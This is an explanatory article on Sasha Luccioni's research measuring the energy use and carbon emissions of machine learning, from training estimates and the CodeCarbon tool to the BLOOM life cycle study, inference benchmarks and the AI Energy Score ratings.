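# Sasha Luccioni's research on the energy use and carbon emissions of machine learning

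## Estimating the emissions of training, 2019 to 2023

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist who measures the electricity use and greenhouse gas emissions of machine learning. Luccioni's *CV* lists a doctorate in cognitive computing from the Université du Québec à Montréal in 2018 and a postdoctoral position from 2019 to 2021 at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. Luccioni then took a research post at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models for download. In May 2026, Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, the former head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group (Goldman, *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, 2026). Luccioni is chief scientific officer of the firm, which does research and advises companies on the environmental impact of their AI.

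Luccioni's research began with training, the computation that produces a model from data. It then covered the whole life cycle of one large language model, BLOOM, and later inference (running a finished model to answer a query or do a task). Most of this work depends on open models, which anyone can download and measure. Closed models are much harder to study because outsiders can use them only through the maker's service.

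### Two papers from 2019

Two papers from the summer of 2019 prompted the work. In the first, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the emissions from training the language models of the day. They ran each model for up to a day and sampled the power draw of the processors, chiefly GPUs, the type used for most machine learning. They then scaled up to the full training times published by the models' makers, added a standard allowance for data center overhead, and converted the electricity to emissions at the average rate for the United States. They estimated emissions of 192 pounds (87 kg) for one training run of a large Transformer, a translation model, and 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many candidate designs. The second figure is about what five cars emit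 over their lifetimes, including fuel.

The famous comparison to five cars rested on an estimate that was far too high. Google had run the search, and in 2022 a team mostly from Google published the real figure of 3.2 tons, 88 times lower, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). They explain that Strubell's group had assumed older GPUs in an average data center, which accounts for a factor of five. Strubell's group had also assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it used small stand-in tasks, which accounts for another factor of nearly 19. Some later papers mistook the emissions of the whole search for those of training a single model, which Patterson and colleagues put at 2.4 kg. They call the original errors understandable, since nobody outside Google had the information. The correction does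 not affect the estimate of 87 kg for an ordinary training run.

In the other paper, *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues criticised research culture. They used "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using ever more computing, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without increasing the amount of computing. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that between 75% and 90% of those from each conference aimed at accuracy. They wanted efficiency to count as well. A 2025 systematic review with the same main title, *Green AI*, treats their definition as the one the literature is built around.

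Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, rather than carbon. Emissions depend on the local electricity supply, so two laboratories could train the same model and publish different numbers, whereas the number of operations is the same everywhere. That number is a reasonable way to compare algorithms but a poor guide to energy use. Patterson and colleagues point out that fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times the energy of one such operation, so a model that does more arithmetic can still run faster. Luccioni's group reported carbon from the start because they wanted researchers to notice the effect of the local electricity supply.

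### The formula and the first calculator

Nearly all of the estimates rest on one multiplication, which Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, write as

C = P × T × I

C is the emissions in CO2-equivalent (CO2eq), the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as the greenhouse gases emitted. P is the power the hardware draws, and T is the training time summed over all the processors, so 16 GPUs running for 24 hours count as 384 hours. Multiplying P by T gives the energy in kilowatt-hours. I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, the grams of CO2eq emitted per kilowatt-hour, which depends on how the electricity is generated.

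In their example, a GPU draws 300 watts for 100 hours and so uses 30 kWh. The same run produces 15 kg of CO2eq on a grid that emits 500 g/kWh and 3 kg on one that emits 100 g/kWh.

Each term in the formula causes problems in practice. Few researchers record the real power draw, so estimates often use thermal design power (TDP), the processor's rated power under full load. This overstates the power draw of a chip that idles for part of the run. The formula also leaves out the energy a data center uses for cooling and power distribution, unless the result is multiplied by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the center's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Patterson and colleagues give an industry average of 1.58 for 2020 and about 1.10 for the large cloud companies. The formula doesn't include embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing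 the hardware and constructing the buildings.

Luccioni's first contribution was a web page that estimates the carbon emissions of training a model. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019) presented this ML Emissions Calculator, which she built with Alexandre Lacoste of the company Element AI, Victor Schmidt of Mila and Thomas Dandres of Polytechnique Montréal. The user enters the type of GPU, the hours of training and the location of the server. The team had matched the GPU server locations of Google, Microsoft and Amazon with public data on the carbon intensity of local grids, and added the rated power of common chips and any offsets each provider bought. They published the data so that anyone could propose corrections.

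Location stood out as a factor in emissions. Within North America, the carbon intensity of electricity ranged from 20 g/kWh in Quebec, which has hydroelectricity, to 736.6 g/kWh in Iowa. Worldwide, Lacoste and colleagues put the difference between a clean grid and one that runs entirely on fossil fuel at a factor of 40. Researchers who rent cloud computing can often choose the region, so picking one with a cleaner grid looked like a way to cut emissions enormously with almost no effort.

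Luccioni and her coauthors recognized that if most people sent their jobs to Quebec, the servers there would fill up and the remaining work would go elsewhere, so the saving for the field as a whole would be much smaller than 40-fold. The estimated saving also depended on which grid data were used. The Iowa figure came from emission factors published in 2011. By Google's own accounting, which Patterson and colleagues use, the company's Iowa data center ran on 93% carbon-free energy in 2020 and was one of the cleanest choices in the country.

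### Tracking energy while the code runs

The calculator estimates emissions after training, from the hardware's rated power and the number of hours the user remembers it running. CodeCarbon, released on 1 December 2020, measures energy use during the run. It is a free package that programmers add to code written in Python, the usual language of machine learning. Luccioni is one of its authors. Mila's *Top AI Experts Create CodeCarbon* (2020) lists the partners as Mila, the data science arm of the consulting firm BCG, Haverford College and the software company Comet.ml.

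By default the package takes a power reading every 15 seconds, according to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*. It reads the GPU through a library from Nvidia, the chip's maker, and the main processor (CPU) through energy counters built into modern chips. If it cannot read the CPU's counters, it uses TDP instead, or as a last resort assumes that the chip draws half its rated power. It estimates memory power from the probable number of memory modules. It then multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of the cloud provider's region or the country, or by a world average of 475 g/kWh if it has neither. It does not count cooling, network traffic or storage. On a GPU that several people share, it attributes the whole chip's power to whoever is running the tracker.

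A CodeCarbon reading is better than a guess based on TDP, but it is still partly an estimate. Bannour and colleagues, whom Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia cite, compared several such tools in 2021 and concluded that the tools' results differ considerably and are consistently too low.

### Moving jobs in space and time

*Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much researchers could cut emissions by choosing where and when to run a job on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Luccioni was one of its ten authors, along with Strubell, Schwartz and three people from Microsoft. They recorded the electricity use of 11 training jobs, from a small image classifier that took under half an hour to a language model with 6.1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 256 GPUs. They then simulated running each job in 16 Azure regions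 at different times in 2020 and calculated the emissions.

"Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances" (2022) used marginal carbon intensity, the emissions from whichever power plants supply the extra electricity when a job starts. The 2019 calculator had used the grid average. The 2022 paper also did not deduct renewable energy certificates or offsets, on the grounds that buying clean energy is not the same as consuming it.

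Region mattered most. Training BERT, a language model, for 36 hours on eight GPUs took 37.3 kWh, which would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. That is a factor of less than four, far below 40. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of regions and some from the marginal measure, since even on a fairly clean grid a gas or coal plant may meet extra demand. Start time mattered less. A six-hour job in the central United States emitted up to 8% more if it started at midnight rather than at six in the morning.

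Dodge and colleagues also tried two ways of scheduling. "Flexible Start" waits for the best moment within a set window and then runs the job straight through. "Pause and Resume" stops the job whenever the grid is dirty and restarts it when the grid is cleaner. The average savings over all regions and the whole year depended heavily on how long the job was:

| Job | Length | Flexible Start, up to 24 extra hours | Pause and Resume, up to 24 extra hours | Pause and Resume, up to double the time |
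|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image model (DenseNet 201) | under half an hour | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| BERT training | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model (partial run) | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

A short job can run during the half hour of the day when electricity is cleanest. An eight-day job runs through clean and dirty hours alike, so it benefits only if its owner is willing to wait another week or so. But long jobs produce most of the emissions. A complete training run of the largest model would have emitted an estimated 21 to 78 tons depending on the region, so an 11% reduction is small compared with the effect of choosing a different region.

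For long jobs, even these savings are upper limits, because the calculation used past data and so assumed perfect knowledge of the grid days ahead, although real forecasts extended only 24 hours. It also assumed that pausing a job adds no overhead. The emissions estimates are also too low because they include only the GPUs, which drew 74% of the power used by the server's main components in the paper's own test.

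### A survey of 95 models

By 2022 there were good emissions figures for a few models but almost none for the field as a whole. For *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Alex Hernandez-Garcia of Mila selected 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021 on five standard tasks, including image classification and machine translation. They asked each paper's first author where the model had been trained, on what hardware and for how long. After several reminders, they had usable answers for 95 models from 77 papers, a response rate of 15.4%.

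That is limited evidence, as Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia acknowledge. They also had no PUE for the data centers and no record of actual power draw, so they based every estimate on TDP. The sample doesn't include the largest training runs. Its longest took a little over 400,000 processor hours, compared with an estimated 3.5 million for GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

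Training emissions in the sample ranged from under 10 kg to around 100 tons of CO2eq per model. The rated power of the chips varied far too little to explain this range, which leaves training time and the carbon intensity of the grid as explanations. Average emissions per model rose about 100-fold between 2012 and the most recent years, but not steadily. Emissions did not rise consistently within any task, those of translation models peaked in 2019, and a few very large recent models raise the average.

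The often-quoted finding is that higher emissions did not generally go with higher accuracy. Image classification was a partial exception, since the two most accurate of the 35 models also emitted the most, though the third-largest emitter did rather poorly. The 30 translation models showed no clear link. There were too few models to tell for question answering (10) and the recognition of names in text (11). The results were similar for energy use, so differences between electricity grids are not hiding a relationship.

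I would be wrong to read this as evidence that computing power buys nothing, and the data cannot support that reading anyway.

 

The models were all new designs that came, on average, within 8% of the best result of their time, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation hard to see. They also span nine years of changing methods. The survey does support the weaker claim that some models reached good accuracy with far lower emissions than competing models.

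The preprint contains two slips. Its table of energy sources lists 73 models that used fossil power (38 coal, 23 gas and 12 oil) and 22 that used hydroelectric or nuclear power, but the text gives 61 and 34. Counting the 12 oil-powered models as low-carbon produces the text's numbers exactly, so the table is almost certainly right. The discussion also gives average emissions per model of 487 "tons" for 2015–2016 and 2,020 tons for 2020–2022, although the whole sample totals only about 253 tons. The authors probably meant kilograms, which would fit that total. Their review of earlier work also repeats the 284-ton estimate for the architecture search without Google's correction from the year before.

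### Did training emissions plateau?

A 100-fold rise is hard to reconcile with the title of the Google paper. Patterson and colleagues predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, processors built for machine learning, cloud data centers with low overhead, and locations with clean electricity. In their main example, the Transformer, these practices together cut the emissions of training a model of the same quality by a factor of 747 between 2017 and 2021. They also reported that machine learning had stayed between 10% and 15% of Google's energy use in sample weeks from 2019, 2020 and 2021.

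Neither argument accounts for growth. The factor of 747 assumes that model quality stays the same, but developers keep improving their models. Google's total energy use was growing, so a steady share of it was growing too.

Later evidence has gone against the forecast. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the training footprint of 234 models from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, and found that energy use and emissions per model grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025. Chips became far more efficient over the same years, as Google's authors had expected, but the models trained on the more efficient chips used more energy in total. Morand and colleagues take this as a sign of a rebound effect, in which savings make larger projects affordable. They also recalculated the trend as if electricity had become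 25% cleaner every year since 2019, and emissions still rose.

They estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, emitted about 15,000 tons of CO2eq, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. The servers' electricity accounts for 10,200 tons, about 40 times the total for all 95 models in *Counting Carbon*.

These figures are rough. Morand and colleagues inferred the training time of 103 models from their computation, and assumed that each model was trained on the average electricity mix of its maker's country. This method gives 220 tons for BLOOM, while published estimates range from 50 to 80. Release date explains only about a third of the variation in energy use, and the rebound effect is an interpretation of a correlation. Still, three- or fourfold errors would not flatten a curve that spans several orders of magnitude. There was no plateau by 2025, though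 the forecast was conditional and the decade is not over.

### Who uses the tools

Both tools gained users early. Patterson and colleagues, who harshly criticized most outside estimates, singled out the ML Emissions Calculator as one of the more successful attempts to simplify the calculation. Hugging Face added emissions to its model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models on its site. In *Displaying carbon emissions for your model*, it describes a field for grams of CO2, with entries for the location, the hardware and the source of the number, and suggests CodeCarbon as one such source. It cites Strubell's paper to explain why emissions are worth reporting.

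The habit of reporting emissions has spread more slowly in research papers. When Mila launched CodeCarbon, it urged users to publish their emissions, and by 2022 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, was asking authors to do so, according to Dodge and colleagues. A year later, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia could name only a few language models whose developers had reported their emissions, including BLOOM and Meta's OPT. Even the figures needed to calculate emissions are often missing. Of the 897 models in the Epoch AI database that Morand and colleagues used, only 131, or 15%, were listed with both a training time and a number of processors.

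## BLOOM: emissions across a language model's life cycle

Most developers who report emissions count only the electricity used for training. Researchers could count more of BLOOM's emissions because the model came out of a public research project. BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that belongs to the French national research center. The model has 176 billion parameters, and its training text covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

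Luccioni helped create BLOOM and then studied its footprint with Sylvain Viguier of the chip company Graphcore and Anne-Laure Ligozat. For their paper, *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023), the computing center gave the three researchers figures on how long its servers last and how busy they are. The researchers could also measure the cluster's power draw directly, and they knew how many GPU hours the project's other experiments had taken.

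Luccioni and her colleagues followed life cycle assessment, which counts the environmental impact of making, using and disposing of equipment, as far as their data allowed. They included manufacturing the servers and GPUs, the electricity for training and, in a separate test, running the finished model. They left out disposal and the manufacture of network and cooling equipment. They also deducted nothing for Jean Zay's waste heat, some of which warms a nearby campus. The study has figures only for greenhouse gases, not for water or minerals.

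### From 24.7 to 50.5 tons

The final training run lasted 118 days and took 1,082,990 GPU hours, on an average of 384 Nvidia A100 chips. Luccioni and colleagues had no continuous record of the power draw, so they used the chip's thermal design power of 400 watts. They thought this reasonable because the GPUs were running at close to full capacity. This gives 433 MWh of electricity, or 24.7 tons of CO2eq at their figure of 57 g/kWh for the French grid. Most earlier estimates covered only this part of a model's emissions.

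The next item was idle power, the electricity that a cluster uses just to be available. With the servers off and the network, storage and cooling on, the part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM drew 27 kW. Turning on the servers with no jobs running added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW. Idle power was therefore about 46% of the 200 kW total. Luccioni and colleagues estimated idle consumption over the whole run at 257 MWh, or 14.6 tons.

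PUE would have accounted for only part of it, because PUE counts all the electricity that reaches a server as computing, even when the server is idle. Applying Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 raises 24.7 tons to about 30. Bouza, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models*, also found high idle use on their own hardware. Left idle for the same length of time, a machine used 73% and 84% as much energy as it did in two small training experiments.

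Manufacturing emissions occur once, so they are usually spread over the equipment's working life. The maker of Jean Zay's servers had published a footprint for a similar model, about 2,500 kg without GPUs. Nvidia had published nothing for the A100, so the study uses a lower-bound estimate of 150 kg per chip from another source. The computing center replaces its machines after six years and keeps them in use 85% of the time, so each runs for about 44,700 hours. That makes BLOOM's share 7.6 tons for the servers and 3.6 tons for the GPUs.

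| Source | Electricity | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs at full rated power | 433 MWh | 24.7 tons | 48.9% |
| Idle power | 257 MWh | 14.6 tons | 28.9% |
| Manufacture of servers and GPUs | – | 11.2 tons | 22.2% |
| Total | 690 MWh | 50.5 tons | 100% |

The electricity total is probably somewhat too high. A GPU's 400 watts already include what it draws when idle, so adding measured idle power counts some of it twice. The measured 200 kW over the length of the run would come to about 564 MWh and 32 tons, compared with 39 tons in the table. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives a different figure for idle power, 45 tons, and a total of 81 tons, with nearly identical figures for the other two items. Both papers first appeared in November 2022.

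The manufacturing figure is more likely to be too low than too high, mainly because the BLOOM study leaves out all storage, power and cooling equipment. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) studied a smaller model trained on a newer part of Jean Zay. They estimate that making this equipment emitted 1,421 tons, against 748 tons for the servers and GPUs. Most of the equipment lasts longer than the servers and GPUs, but its manufacturing emissions are still higher per year of use. The BLOOM study's guess of 150 kg per GPU has held up fairly well. Nvidia has since published a footprint that works out at 164 kg for each H100, a newer chip, though its scope is only partial.

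The estimate of manufacturing emissions also depends heavily on how long the hardware is assumed to last. Morand and colleagues assume three years at 50% use, which they consider typical of very large commercial data centers. Under those assumptions, BLOOM's share would be about 38 tons instead of 11.2.

### The same model on another grid

BLOOM's low emissions are mostly due to France's low-carbon electricity. At the US average of 385 g/kWh, the same 433 MWh would have produced about 167 tons instead of 24.7. Luccioni and colleagues give figures of 502 tons for GPT-3, 352 for DeepMind's Gopher and 70 for Meta's OPT. BLOOM emitted about a third as much as OPT, although it used a third more electricity.

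The comparison changes if all the models are assumed to run on the same grid. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) recalculated emissions for OPT and BLOOM in *LLaMA*, the paper on Meta's next family of language models, using the US average carbon intensity and a PUE of 1.1. BLOOM had the highest estimate, 183 tons, followed by the largest LLaMA model at 173 and OPT at 137. These estimates are useful for comparing how much energy the training runs needed, but they are not the actual emissions from training OPT and BLOOM.

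The clean grid also increases manufacturing's share of emissions. With the study's figures for electricity use and hardware, manufacturing would be about 4% of the total at the US average carbon intensity, compared with 22% in France. For Lucie 7B, Léobet and colleagues used a French carbon intensity of 21.7 g/kWh for 2024, and manufacturing came to 46%. So the BLOOM study's percentages don't apply to models trained elsewhere, even if its method does.

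An emissions estimate can be far off if it assumes the wrong grid. Morand and colleagues estimated 220 tons for BLOOM, probably because they assumed a grid with a carbon intensity close to the US average. At that average, with 20% added for overhead, BLOOM's electricity would produce 200 tons.

BLOOM's real location was public, so anyone could spot the error. If a developer keeps the location secret, an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or four without anyone knowing. Morand and colleagues point out that most of their other checks came much closer. Their figure for GPT-4 is near an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tons, but that estimate also came from outside OpenAI.

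### The rest of the project

Before the final run, BigScience trained smaller models to settle on a design, including one with 104 billion parameters whose training emitted 15.2 tons. Across all of the project's experiments, the GPUs alone used 1,163 MWh of electricity, which produced 66.3 tons of emissions. The final run made up 37% of this total, the other models 54%, and evaluation, data processing and similar work the rest.

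That is roughly in line with other projects. OPT's developers had said that experiments and preliminary versions about doubled their model's footprint, and Morand and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Morrison and others in which development runs made up at least half of the total. An estimate of the final run alone can therefore miss more than half of a project's emissions.

The study's total for BigScience, 123.8 tons, seems to contain a mistake. Luccioni and colleagues appear to have added the whole project's 73.3 tons for idle power and manufacturing to the 50.5 tons for the final run, a figure that already includes both. Adding the 73.3 tons to the 66.3 tons for all the experiments gives about 140 tons.

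### What it took to keep BLOOM running

After its one-time training, a model keeps drawing power for as long as it is available. To measure this, Luccioni and colleagues tracked BLOOM with CodeCarbon for about 18 days on a Google Cloud server with 16 A100 GPUs. BLOOM received 230,768 requests, an average of 558 an hour, and answered each one as it arrived instead of batching several together to save energy. The server used 914 kWh in total. The grid emitted 394 g of CO2eq per kWh, so emissions came to about 20 kg a day.

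Most of this electricity went to keeping the model loaded in memory so that it could respond at once. Even in ten-minute periods with almost no requests, the server used about 0.28 kWh, roughly 75% of its average. CodeCarbon estimates memory power instead of measuring it, and memory made up 23% of the total, but the GPU readings alone give the same percentage, with 1,252 watts at the lowest point and 1,664 on average.

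This makes any figure per request depend on traffic. Dividing the total by the number of requests gives about 4 watt-hours each, of which 3 are a share of the energy the server uses regardless of traffic and 1 is the extra energy for the request. If that extra energy stayed the same, the figure would be about 18 watt-hours on a server that received 100 requests an hour. At ten times the actual traffic, it would be about 1.3, assuming the server could keep up.

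One lightly used server is also weak evidence of whether training or use matters more over a model's life. This server would have needed more than 20 years to use as much electricity as BLOOM's final training run, but only about three and a half years to match the run's 24.7 tons of emissions, because the server's grid was seven times as carbon-intensive. A popular service needs many servers, and industry estimates of inference's share varied at the time. A 2019 article estimated that inference made up 80–90% of Nvidia's machine learning workload, while Meta attributed about a third of its machine learning footprint to inference.

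### Later life cycle studies

Some later work builds directly on the BLOOM study. Morand and colleagues write that the tool behind their estimates uses the study's method; Ligozat worked on both. They add that Morrison's group also built on the study. Léobet and colleagues call it the most complete earlier study of its kind.

The BLOOM study has a weaker link to the best-known company assessment, which the French developer Mistral AI published in July 2025 and described as the first comprehensive life cycle analysis of an AI model. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), Mistral Large 2 had caused 20,400 tons of CO2eq after 18 months of use, and a reply of 400 tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes) emitted 1.14 grams. The assessment also covered water use and mineral depletion, and two outside consultancies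 reviewed it. Mistral's announcement does not mention BLOOM. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, cites Luccioni in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), but for a later paper on the lack of environmental disclosure.

Mistral's total is about 400 times BLOOM's 50.5 tons, but it includes a year and a half of commercial use. Readers can't tell how much came from training because the published breakdown combines training and inference, at 85.5% of the total, with server hardware listed separately at 11%. The programmer Simon Willison found it frustrating that training and inference were combined (Willison (2025), in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a blog post named after the announcement). Luccioni similarly complained in Ars Technica's *Mistral’s new “environmental audit” shows how much AI is hurting the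 planet* that the report lacked details of the method and a figure for total energy use.

Mistral also had to approximate the footprint of its GPUs, as the BLOOM study had three years earlier. Luccioni has since worked on this problem with Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) in *More than Carbon*, a life cycle assessment of training on the A100, the type of chip used to train BLOOM. They found that electricity was still the largest source of training's climate impact, while manufacturing and disposal accounted for most of its toxicity and mineral use.

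That summary of the A100 results comes from *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), in which Lambert and Luccioni reviewed 61 works on AI's environmental footprint from 2019 to 2025. They divided the life cycle into eight stages, drawing partly on the BLOOM study, and counted how many works covered each. Inference appeared in 36, training in 31, infrastructure in 25 and hardware manufacturing in 20. Most of the 25 covered infrastructure only through an overhead factor such as PUE. Experimentation and disposal appeared in eight each, and dataset creation in five.

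No work treated adapting a finished model, such as fine-tuning it for a particular task, as a separate stage. Lambert and Luccioni think this could be a serious omission, because thousands of users may adapt the same popular model and together use more energy than its original training. They recommend that researchers state which stages they cover, measure energy directly where they can and publish the raw measurements, as the BLOOM team did.

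## Measuring models in use and rating them, 2023 to 2025

The BLOOM deployment test covered one model on one server. To study inference more broadly, Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell measured 88 open models on ten common tasks for *Power Hungry Processing* (2023). Jernite worked with Luccioni at Hugging Face, and Strubell had led the 2019 study of training emissions. They presented the paper at a conference in 2024.

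### Energy by task

For each of ten tasks, Luccioni and colleagues chose three popular datasets and eight of the most downloaded single-task models on Hugging Face. Each model processed 1,000 inputs from each dataset for its task, one at a time, while CodeCarbon logged the energy used. The team ran every test ten times. Besides these 80 models, they studied eight general-purpose ones.

All the tests ran on Nvidia A100 GPUs in an Amazon data center in Oregon. The first version of the paper lists the hardware as a single GPU, but the current version lists a node of eight GPUs and includes the energy used by the idle ones.

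| Task | Mean energy per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Text classification (e.g. is this review positive?) | 2 Wh |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 3 Wh |
| Filling in a missing word | 3 Wh |
| Labeling words (e.g. as names) | 4 Wh |
| Image classification | 7 Wh |
| Finding objects in an image | 38 Wh |
| Text generation | 47 Wh |
| Summarization | 49 Wh |
| Image captioning | 63 Wh |
| Image generation | 2,907 Wh |

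Image generation took about 1,450 times as much energy as text classification. A classifier only chooses from a short list of labels, while a text generator repeats its computation for every token and an image generator produces a whole picture. Larger models generally used more energy, but the task mattered more than model size.

The figure for text generation is a poor guide to chatbots, because each model generated only ten tokens per prompt. The paper's emissions figures also don't match the carbon intensity it gives for the Oregon grid, 297.6 g/kWh. Dividing emissions by energy use gives about 139 g/kWh, both for the most energy-intensive image model and for the general-purpose models. Comparisons between models still hold, because all of them ran in the same place.

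### The phone charge

The paper's most widely quoted finding is that generating one image takes nearly as much energy as charging a smartphone. This figure is for Stable Diffusion XL, the most energy-intensive model tested, which used 11.49 kWh to generate 1,000 images, or about 11.5 Wh per image.

In the first version of the paper, Luccioni and colleagues cited the US Environmental Protection Agency for a figure of 0.012 kWh per phone charge, so generating 1,000 images took as much energy as about 950 charges, or nearly one per image. The current version keeps the same measured energy for the model but uses 0.022 kWh per charge, which gives 522 charges, or about half a charge per image.

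The figure of half a phone charge per image is for the least efficient model in the sample, Stable Diffusion XL. The median image model used 1.35 kWh per 1,000 images, or about 6% of a phone charge per image at the newer value for a charge. In a later test on a newer chip, the Nvidia H100, Stable Diffusion XL used 1.64 kWh per 1,000 images, a seventh of its original figure, according to the AI Energy Score leaderboard. However, that test counted only GPU energy, and idle GPUs probably accounted for much of the earlier total.

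### General-purpose and specialised models

The eight general-purpose models came from two families: BLOOMz, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, and Google's Flan-T5. They ranged from 222 million to 11 billion parameters. Luccioni and colleagues gave them three of the specialised models' tasks, using the same inputs with a written instruction added.

On text classification, a specialised model based on BERT emitted 0.32 g of CO2eq per 1,000 queries. Two general-purpose models emitted more: Flan-T5-XL 2.66 g (8 times as much) and BLOOMz-7B 4.67 g (15 times). On question answering, a larger BERT model emitted 0.70 g, and the smallest general-purpose models about 2.4 g. The gap was wider on one set of science questions, where the best specialised models emitted 0.3 g and general-purpose models 10 g. For summaries, specialised models emitted 4–10 g and general-purpose models 20–30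 g, mostly, it seems, because the general-purpose models were larger.

The abstract describes general-purpose models as "orders of magnitude more expensive" than specialised ones, even allowing for size. The difference in these examples ranges from about 3 to 30 times, so one order of magnitude is a fairer summary. A plausible explanation is that a specialised classifier picks one of two labels, while a general-purpose model has to generate the word "positive" from its entire vocabulary.

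The general-purpose models used more energy, but on text classification they were more accurate on average, and their accuracy varied less. Training one model for many tasks can also take less energy than training many separate models, although heavy use can cancel that saving. Luccioni and colleagues saw no convincing evidence that well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation needed general-purpose models. That is a reasonable reading of their energy results, but they didn't test a working search engine.

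### When use overtakes training

A single query takes far less energy than training, so the question is how many queries it takes to catch up. For BLOOMz-7B, Luccioni and colleagues added the 51,686 kWh used to train the original model to the 7,571 kWh used to adapt it to follow instructions. They divided the total by 0.0001 kWh per query:

(51,686 + 7,571) / 0.0001 ≈ 593 million queries

"Power Hungry Processing" estimated that the smallest BLOOMz model would have to answer about 205 million queries to use as much energy as its training and fine-tuning, and the largest one tested about 593 million. The paper cited an estimate of 10 million daily ChatGPT users, who would reach 593 million queries in about two months at one query each.

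That doesn't give a date for ChatGPT, whose training energy and energy per query were both unknown. The break-even point also depends on how a model is run. If batching cut the energy per query to a tenth, BLOOMz-7B would need nearly 6 billion queries to break even. Longer answers would reduce the number needed, and BLOOMz-7B's answers in these tests averaged only 1 to 12 tokens.

### A star rating for models

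Luccioni next wanted a label that people could use to choose a model. By June 2024 the idea had the working name "Energy Star ratings", after the American efficiency label for appliances. The name appears in the title of a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni* (2024).

The result was the AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face launched in February 2025 with Salesforce, Carnegie Mellon University and the language model developer Cohere. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) describes a public leaderboard of 166 models on ten tasks, with one to five stars for each model. Eight of the tasks were the same as in 2023. Speech recognition and sentence similarity replaced the other two.

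The AI Energy Score tests are more tightly controlled than those of 2023. For each task, the team drew 1,000 inputs in equal parts from three existing datasets. Each model processes them ten times on H100 GPUs, one query at a time. The score counts only the GPU's energy, because other components vary more from one computer to another.

The score covers energy rather than carbon because emissions depend on where a model runs. Schwartz and colleagues raised the same objection to carbon reporting in 2019. Users who know the data center and its location can calculate emissions from the energy measurements.

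A model's stars show how its energy use compares with that of other models on the same task, and text generators are rated within three classes based on the hardware they need. A model's rating can change when new models join the list, even if its measured energy stays the same.

The AI Energy Score documentation describes the star ratings in two incompatible ways, as five equal divisions of the energy range and as five equal-sized groups of models. The published ratings fit the first description, so one model that uses far more energy than the rest can widen the range enough to give nearly all the others five stars. In question answering, the model with the lowest energy use needs about 0.06 Wh per 1,000 queries and T5-base needs 34 Wh, yet both have five stars. The energy figures on the leaderboard are therefore more useful than the stars. Neither reflects the quality of the answers, and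 the documentation tells users to check accuracy and speed separately.

### What reasoning costs

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For the December 2025 version of the score, Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, then at Salesforce, tested 40 open models, some with reasoning both on and off. The prompts ranged from simple facts to harder mathematics. Metz and Bass (2025) reported in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* that reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average. An earlier version of the story (Bloomberg, 2025) gave a factor of 100, but the project's announcement on Hugging Face also gives 30.

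The announcement puts most of the increase down to length, with reasoning models producing 300 to 800 times more tokens. Individual models varied widely:

| Model | Reasoning off, Wh per 1,000 queries | Reasoning on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12 | 547 | 46 times |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 4 | 1,479 | 352 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50 | 7,627 | about 150 times |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18 | 9,462 | 514 times |
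| SmolLM3-3B | 18 | 12,791 | 697 times |

All five increases are well above the average of 30. The average probably compares the two groups as a whole, and the group without reasoning includes large models that use more than 1,000 Wh. Model size also did not reliably predict energy use once reasoning was on. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, used more energy than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used 8,504 Wh on its highest reasoning setting and 5,313 Wh on its lowest.

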